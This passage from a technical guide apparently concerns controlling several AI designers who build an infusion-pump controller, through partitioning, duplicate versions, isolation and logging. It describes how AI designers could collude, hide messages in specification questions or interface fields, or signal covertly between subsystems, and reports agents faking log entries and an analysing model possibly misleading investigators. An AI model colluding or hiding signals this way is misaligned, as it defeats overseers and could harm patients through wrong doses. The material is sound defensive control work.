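The experiment is more useful as a warning about detecting collusion. When the researchers prompted the pair to collude, 79 percent of models gained an advantage, and a judge's score rose noticeably for the same percentage. Without the prompt, the judge's score rose for only 11 percent. Some of the other unprompted gains may have been chance, but a reviewer looking for open discussion of a plan could also have missed real coordination.

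### Traits that pass between related models

Two designers can also share a property because of their training, even if they never exchange anything while they work. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told one model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes favoured cats too, although the numbers contained no reference to cats.

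Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Others have since found it in a small Google model.

The trait passes when developers train one model on another's output, and there is no evidence that a designer would acquire it just by reading a colleague's code. The known cases involve models of common origin, so they give little reason to expect the same transfer between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that needs relatively little computation because it adjusts a small set of added values and leaves the original model unchanged. If that is right, other training methods may not produce the effect.

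The effect could still matter to a manufacturer that trains its designers on its own archive. Suppose D wrote most of the approved pump code, and A and D are based on the same model. Training A on that code could give it some of D's habits, even if reviewers had removed every visible sign of them. The manufacturer should therefore check what each designer was trained on, as well as which company sells it.

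### Conditions to verify

The organisation should check four conditions before work starts and again whenever a supplier updates a model.

| Condition | How to arrange it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Different developers and model lineages | Ask each supplier which base model it uses and whether it trained on another designer's output | Compare the designers' mistakes on an older component whose correct behaviour is known |
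| No shared workspace or memory | Give each designer its own accounts, storage and tools, and clear its memory after each job | Have an engineer try to reach one workspace from another |
| No knowledge of who builds what | Use neutral labels, assign work at random and leave other designers out of the instructions | Search instructions, files and file histories for names of models and companies |
| A record of every exchange | Store the record where no designer can change it | Send harmless test messages and check that they all appear |

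Lineage is the hardest to verify, because suppliers may not disclose what they trained their models on. Whatever the suppliers say about lineage, the organisation should count two designers as one if they make nearly identical mistakes.

The ban on shared workspaces has to cover every service that more than one designer can write to, including tools not intended for communication. The engineer can test for leaks by putting a unique, harmless phrase in one designer's workspace and searching for it in the others' files. A match proves there is a leak, but a failed search doesn't rule one out.

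Even with neutral labels, a designer may recognise another model's style, or guess that an organisation building a medical device is using several designers. Withholding the details still makes coordination harder, because a designer trying to cooperate can't tell which models the others are.

Designers working on competing versions of the same component don't need any contact with each other. But they share the written channel for questions about the specification, and a designer could hide a message in a question if the organisation forwarded it word for word. A person should therefore reword each question before sending it and the answer to all the designers.

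Records need to be protected, and someone needs to read them. METR estimates that the agents whose logs it received were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board, but most of the logs had small gaps, so they captured only a little over 90 percent of that activity. About 7 percent of the agents' own logs contained false entries that they had made as small tests. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to analyse the material but could not check all of it by hand.

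The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyse the agents. It often adopted the agents' point of view, and METR couldn't rule out that it was deliberately misleading. An organisation that uses AI to read its records should choose a model unrelated to the designers, and should keep exchanges between designers few enough for people to read the important ones themselves.

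### What partitioned designers still have to exchange

Designers working on separate subsystems can't be completely isolated from each other. B can't write the dose calculation without knowing the units, range and timing of A's flow readings, and both designers need to hear about changes. The organisation can still limit this exchange.

The safest method is to send all communication between designers through the owner of the interface. Designer B needs to know what the flow-sensing subsystem does, but not which model built it. When designer A proposes a change to the interface contract, the owner rewrites it in a standard form and gives B the new contract without revealing who asked for the change.

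A standard form also limits how much hidden information the designers can pass to each other. Ten fields with four options each allow about a million combinations, or 20 bits. That is far too little to work out a new plan, although it could be enough to select one that both designers already know. Free-text comments could carry much more, so the form shouldn't have any.

Designers that share a training history are more likely to share a plan that a short signal could activate. Using designers from different lineages therefore matters more under partitioning than one might expect from the narrow channel alone.

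Replacing conversation with a form may reduce quality only slightly, since messages did little to help the agents that Khatua and colleagues tested succeed. But when a contract omits something, designers that can't talk have to wait for the owner to resolve it, and an owner under pressure may be tempted to let them sort it out directly. If that happens, the organisation should record the whole conversation and check both subsystems again, because the designers no longer count as separate on that boundary.

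The finished subsystems can also signal each other while the pump is running. A's subsystem might send an unusual but permitted series of readings that B's subsystem treats as a command to change the dose. Testing either subsystem alone with ordinary inputs wouldn't reveal this. The integrator can run B's subsystem with A's real readings and then with readings from an independent simulator that reports the same flow. If the commanded rates differ by more than normal sensor noise would explain, someone should find out what B's subsystem is responding to.

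## Choosing and combining the arrangements

An organisation can use both arrangements in one product, dividing the design among several designers and asking two or three of them to build the same subsystem where that is worth the extra resources. It should decide for each subsystem separately, starting from a specific harm it wants to prevent.

### Four questions to ask about each subsystem

1. Can this subsystem cause the harm on its own? If it can't, partitioning already protects well and one version may be enough. If it can, the organisation should first try to remove that ability by tightening the subsystem's permissions. If that isn't possible, it should have more than one designer build the subsystem.
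2. Can the organisation compare versions against a settled answer? A second version is most useful where the specification determines the output. Where the specification leaves a lot open, most differences will be harmless, so the organisation should specify more before it pays for more versions.
3. Does the organisation understand the interfaces well? If nobody can describe a boundary precisely, it is safer to give both sides to one designer and have another designer build the same combined piece.
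4. What can the organisation spend on building, comparing and joining? If the budget is tight, it should spend first on the subsystems that can do the most damage.

The hardest case is a subsystem that can cause the harm on its own but has no settled answer. It often helps to split off the part the organisation can specify exactly and duplicate only that part.

The table applies the questions to the pump, where the harm is a wrong dose. It assumes that the earlier permissions and the contract for flow readings are in place.

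| Subsystem | Can it cause a wrong dose alone? | Is there a settled answer? | Are the interfaces clear? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow sensing | Yes, by reporting the wrong flow | Mostly, because a test rig can measure the true flow | Yes | Two versions |
| Dose calculation | Yes, up to the drug's maximum rate | Yes, since it is nearly all arithmetic | Not for pauses, which need a contract first | Three versions, one by an engineer |
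| Motor drive | Yes | Yes for the maximum-rate check; the rest needs physical measurement | Clear for commands, less so for the motor itself | One version, plus a second version of the maximum-rate check |
| Alarms | Yes, by slowing the infusion when nothing is wrong | Yes for thresholds, but not for delays or log entries | Mostly | Two versions, after the organisation has specified the delays and the log format |

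The dose calculation gets the most versions because its faults can do serious damage and are easy to see when versions are compared. An engineer writes one version because pairs of human and AI programs did well in Almeida and colleagues' study. The motor drive needs less duplication because the organisation can test the drive by weighing the fluid it delivers.

The best arrangement depends on the harm to be prevented. For a harm that builds up gradually, such as battery drain, one version of each subsystem may be enough. Restricting what the alarm subsystem can read is more useful for keeping patient details out of the log than building a second version of it. If two harms require different numbers of versions, the organisation should use the higher number.

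### Building every subsystem twice

If several subsystems need a second version, the organisation can spread the work so that no two designers share more than one subsystem.

| Subsystem | Designers |
|---|---|
| Flow sensing | A and B |
| Dose calculation | B and C |
| Motor drive | C and D |
| Alarms | D and A |

If B is bad, it affects one version of flow sensing and one of the dose calculation. A and C have built the other versions, so the organisation can compare B's work with theirs.

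Two designers that coordinate are more dangerous than one acting alone. Of the six possible pairs, four (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and A) control both versions of one subsystem, so comparing those versions may reveal nothing. The other two pairs (A and C, B and D) don't control both versions of any subsystem. If the organisation suspects that two of its designers are related, it should give them the roles of one of these two pairs.

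The organisation could also give flow sensing and the dose calculation to A and B, and the motor drive and alarms to C and D. Only two of the six pairs of designers would then control both versions of any subsystem, but each of those two pairs would control two whole subsystems. This layout is better if one bad subsystem is enough to cause the harm, while the overlapping layout is better if the harm requires two bad subsystems and any two would do.

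The organisation also has to choose which versions to ship. It can still use one subsystem from each designer, either A's flow sensing, B's dose calculation, C's motor drive and D's alarms, or B's flow sensing, C's dose calculation, D's motor drive and A's alarms. If both sets are good enough, it can pick one at random. Each designer then supplies a quarter of the controller, as under plain partitioning, but every shipped subsystem has been compared with a competing version. If the organisation instead picks the best version of each subsystem, one designer could supply half of the controller.

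The next table uses the probabilities from the earlier model and assumes that designers don't coordinate. It also assumes, perhaps optimistically, that comparing two versions misses 30 percent of harmful properties, the same as comparing four. For overlapping pairs, it assumes that designers correct any version that fails the comparison, so each designer still supplies one subsystem.

| | Partitioning | Overlapping pairs | Full duplication |
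|---|---|---|---|
| Building jobs | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Pairs of versions to compare | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| Subsystems each designer works on | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Subsystems that two designers control completely | 2 | 1 or 0 | 0 |
| Risk if one bad subsystem is enough | 18.5% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| Risk if harm takes two bad subsystems | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

Overlapping pairs work best when harm requires two bad subsystems. The risk of harm in that case rises to about 0.3 percent if the organisation replaces a rejected version with its partner, because one designer may then supply two subsystems. When one bad subsystem is enough to cause harm, the risk is slightly higher than the 5 percent for a single designer, because all four designers still contribute to the shipped controller.

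Permissions can reduce both the risk and the work. If they leave only one subsystem able to cause the harm, the organisation needs a second version of only that subsystem. Five building jobs then reduce the risk to 1.5 percent, the same level that full duplication reaches with sixteen.

### Assignment rules from chip design

Chip designers who buy parts from vendors they don't trust have developed similar rules. In *Building trustworthy systems using untrusted components*, Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri combine duplication, diversity and isolation to protect a chip whose parts may contain malicious logic. The rules apply when a design tool assigns each operation, such as an addition, to a part. The tool assigns the same operation to parts from different vendors so that the chip can compare the results. It also uses different vendors for any two operations where one uses the other's result.

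Assigning connected operations to parts from different vendors makes it harder for a malicious part to send a hidden signal to another part from the same vendor. *High-level synthesis for security and trust*, an earlier paper by the same group (Rajendran, Zhang and colleagues, 2013), states that the assignment rules are meant to prevent this kind of collusion.

The pump would need six designers to follow both rules completely. Flow sensing, the dose calculation and the alarms all exchange data, so their six versions would each need a different designer. The motor drive has no direct connection to flow sensing, so the two designers who built flow sensing could build it too. With only four designers, the organisation can still follow the rule in the shipped controller by using one subsystem from each. If a late fault forces it to replace one version with the other, one designer will supply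 two subsystems, and the organisation should check whether they are connected.

The chip rules support dividing work according to both which parts communicate and how much each designer builds. But most of a pump controller's behaviour has no single right answer, unlike an addition. The rules also depend on different vendors not working together, and different company names are only weak evidence that AI designers are separate.

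### What the extra versions cost

One recent project shows how cheaply AI can now write extra versions, and which costs remain.

Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, reports building a vector drawing application five times, with full versions in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python and a less complete one for web browsers. All five used a shared specification of about 23,000 lines, and the full versions each contain 59,000 to 95,000 lines of code. Hickey worked alone with Claude Code. He estimates that the project took 120 to 160 hours of evening work over seven weeks, and that one developer would normally need one to two years of full-time work for a single version.

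Manual testing took up more of Hickey's remaining time than writing the specification or the code. The project had about 4,600 automated tests, but they missed many differences in appearance, timing and behaviour, so he also compared the versions by hand. The panel for choosing colours alone had 98 manual checks, so testing it once in all five versions would take 490 checks.

According to Hickey, the second version revealed most of the gaps in the specification, the third exposed some subtler ones, and later versions mainly confirmed that earlier corrections had worked. He thinks three or four versions would have given most of the benefit. This is his impression of one project, not a measured result.

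In one of Hickey's examples, three of the four full versions mishandled a colour made from four inks. Setting black to 100 percent hides the other three inks, and these versions also reset them to zero, so a user who then reduced the black had lost the original colour. The fourth version kept the values, and Hickey changed the specification to require this.

The project tested whether one person could feasibly build several versions and whether comparing them would improve a specification. It did not test separate AI designers. All five versions came from one developer and one family of models, which kept shared notes between sessions, and Hickey carried changes from one version to the next in a fixed order. Each version also built much of its interface by interpreting the shared specification directly. Hickey acknowledges that the versions weren't independent, and he didn't measure how often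 they failed together. The estimate of time saved has no control group, and his long experience with drawing software may have helped.

The table gives an invented budget for the pump, in days of human work. It allows one day to supervise building each version, three days to review and test it, two days to compare each extra version with the others, and two days to join and test each of the five boundaries.

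| | Partitioning | Overlapping pairs | Full duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Reviewing and testing | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Comparing | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| Joining | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 26 | 50 | 98 |

Suppose that a version would take 20 days to build without AI. Partitioning would then take 102 days and overlapping pairs 202, so the second set of versions would add 100 days. With AI, the second set adds 24 days, only four of which are for building, so even instant code generation would save only four more days.

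Some versions will also fail their first tests, as 21 of 69 did in Ron and colleagues' experiment. At that rate, two or three of the eight jobs in the overlapping layout would need another attempt, though choosing good models should lower the number.

The amount of maintenance depends on how many versions of each subsystem the organisation ships. If it ships one, it has to certify and maintain four subsystems under any of the arrangements. It can keep the unused versions for testing later updates, but only if it updates them whenever the specification changes. If the pump runs both versions of every subsystem, the organisation has to certify and maintain all eight versions, as well as the code that decides between them.

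### The Space Shuttle's backup software

Running a second version in the finished product can also create new faults. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) describes how this happened on the Space Shuttle. Garman was deputy chief of NASA's Spacecraft Software Division at the time.

During critical phases of flight, four of the Shuttle's five onboard computers ran identical software, so the spacecraft could keep operating fully after one computer failed and return safely after a second failed. But a serious software fault could have stopped all four at once, so in 1976 NASA decided to put separate backup software on the fifth.

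IBM wrote the primary software and Rockwell wrote the backup. They worked from the same requirements and used the same programming language and compiler, but each wrote its own operating system. The backup didn't vote, but it tracked the flight by monitoring the data the primary computers collected. The astronauts could give it control with a switch, but they couldn't switch back.

On April 10, 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first scheduled launch, the backup failed to synchronise with the primary software. According to NASA's *40 Years Ago*, managers called off the launch, and the crew prepared for another attempt two days later.

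The fault was in the primary software, not the backup as the engineers suspected. The primary software had been running normally for almost 30 hours. When the first computer started, it calculated when its repeating tasks should begin. About two years earlier, a change had added a short delay to a routine that ran before this calculation, and engineers had later lengthened the delay. As a result, the computer could use a time slightly in the future as the current time. At each start-up, there was then about a 1 in 67 chance that it would calculate that the planned start time had already passed and begin almost all its tasks one cycle late.

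A few tasks still ran at the original time, so they seemed to be one cycle early. One of them collected commands sent from the ground. The backup's designers had made it stop listening when the primary software requested data at an unexpected time, so that a failing primary couldn't corrupt the backup. The backup therefore ignored the data it needed. Restarting the computers cleared the problem, and the Shuttle launched on April 12.

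Garman did not consider the fault dangerous in flight. It delayed the launch because the two pieces of software had to stay synchronized. Engineers had changed the timing of the primary software late in its development to allow this, but they hadn't converted every task. Garman writes that people on the project still disagreed about whether the backup had made the whole system more reliable, although nearly everyone working on the primary software felt more comfortable having it.

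For the pump, this supports comparing versions before release and shipping only one, unless a backup is clearly necessary. A backup should need as few changes to the main version as possible. The organisation should also test complete start-ups with both versions running. It would take about 200 fresh starts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 67 starts. Garman says that most Shuttle simulations skipped a full start to save money.

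We can't tell from the Shuttle case how often two AI-built versions would share a fault. The Shuttle also had trained astronauts who could decide within moments whether to switch to the other version, while a patient using a pump may be asleep and unable to make that decision.

### Flight computers at Boeing and Airbus

Boeing considered using different software versions in the 777 airliner but chose a mixture of common and different parts. The aircraft has three primary flight computers, which turn the pilots' inputs into commands for the control surfaces. Each computer has three processing units, called lanes, that do the same calculations. FlightGlobal reports that the lanes use different microprocessors.

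According to *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), two lanes within each flight computer can declare the third failed when it disagrees with them. The three computers also compare their commands, and each sends on the middle value, so a single extreme value never reaches the control surfaces.

All the lanes run software from the same source code, written in the programming language Ada. Hill (1997), who was chief engineer for the aircraft's embedded software, says in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"* that Boeing originally planned to use three languages but chose one after long study. Boeing reasoned that most errors came from requirements that were wrong or that programmers misunderstood. Close communication with the people who wrote the requirements reduced misunderstandings, but isolating the programming teams made this harder. University experiments had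 also shown that isolated teams could make similar errors.

Accounts differ on how much the schedule mattered. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reported that the control system was so hard to assemble and test that Boeing abandoned a conservative development strategy to meet its deadline. The final flight-control software arrived 11 months late, four weeks before Boeing delivered the first aircraft. Hill calls the newspaper's coverage biased and says that switching to one language raised Boeing's short-term costs. That is evidence against the switch being simply an attempt to save money, but pressure to finish may still have played a part.

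Boeing's design protects against a fault in one type of processor, or in the compiler that prepares the code for it, but not against a mistake in the source code they all share. Running one AI designer's code on three kinds of processor would therefore do very little to reduce an organisation's dependence on that designer.

Boeing's point about requirements still applies to AI designers. But its objection to isolation is weaker, because one person can send the same clarification to all of them. Hickey's project also suggests that a second version can expose misunderstandings that went unnoticed in conversation.

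Comparing calculations also doesn't help when they all use the same bad data. On August 1, 2005, a Boeing 777 on autopilot had what Johnson and Holloway call a significant upset. Software in the unit that supplied motion data had accepted readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the primary flight computers and autopilot used the result. Similarly, three dose calculations that receive the same wrong flow reading will probably agree on the wrong rate. The pump therefore needs a check on the flow reading as well as several versions of the calculation.

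The Airbus A320 has five flight control computers of two types, with different hardware and software, according to PlaneFYI's *Flight Control Computer*, an aviation reference page. The two computers of the first type normally control pitch and roll. The three of the second type regularly operate the spoilers (panels on top of the wings) and also serve as a backup, since they can take over pitch control with a modified set of control rules.

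A manufacturer could borrow the idea behind the Airbus design by having one AI designer build the full dose calculation and another build a simple fallback that holds a preset safe rate. The fallback would have a separate, shorter specification, so it would be less likely to repeat a mistake in the main specification. But because the two would do different jobs, the manufacturer could compare them only in the few situations where they should give the same result. The manufacturer would also still have to test whether AI designers make different mistakes, since the Airbus design doesn't show that they would.

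### Checking an arrangement already in place

Someone judging an existing arrangement should ask for records as well as descriptions. If time is short, the log of disagreements between versions is a good place to start, because it shows whether anyone compared the versions and what happened afterwards.

| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm should the arrangement prevent, and which subsystems can cause it alone? | A list of those subsystems and the permissions that the system enforces | A general claim that several designers are safer |
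| Who controls the architecture, the interfaces and the connecting code? | Named people, or AI systems that don't build any subsystems | One AI system controls all three |
| What did each designer contribute to the shipped product? | A comparison of the released files with the files each designer delivered | Only a plan of who was supposed to build what |
| How often do the designers make the same mistakes? | Test results on an older component with known answers | Only a list of different suppliers |
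| What did comparing the versions reveal? | A cause and a decision for every disagreement | An empty log, or a record of votes without explanations |
| How many planted faults did the reviewers miss? | Separate results for different kinds of fault | Nobody has planted any |
| When did the subsystems first run together? | Early tests that include full start-ups, bad readings and a physical measurement of the output | Only tests of separate subsystems |
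| What happens if a supplier changes a model or the project runs late? | Written rules on which tests to repeat and who may drop a version | The project manager can drop a version to save time |
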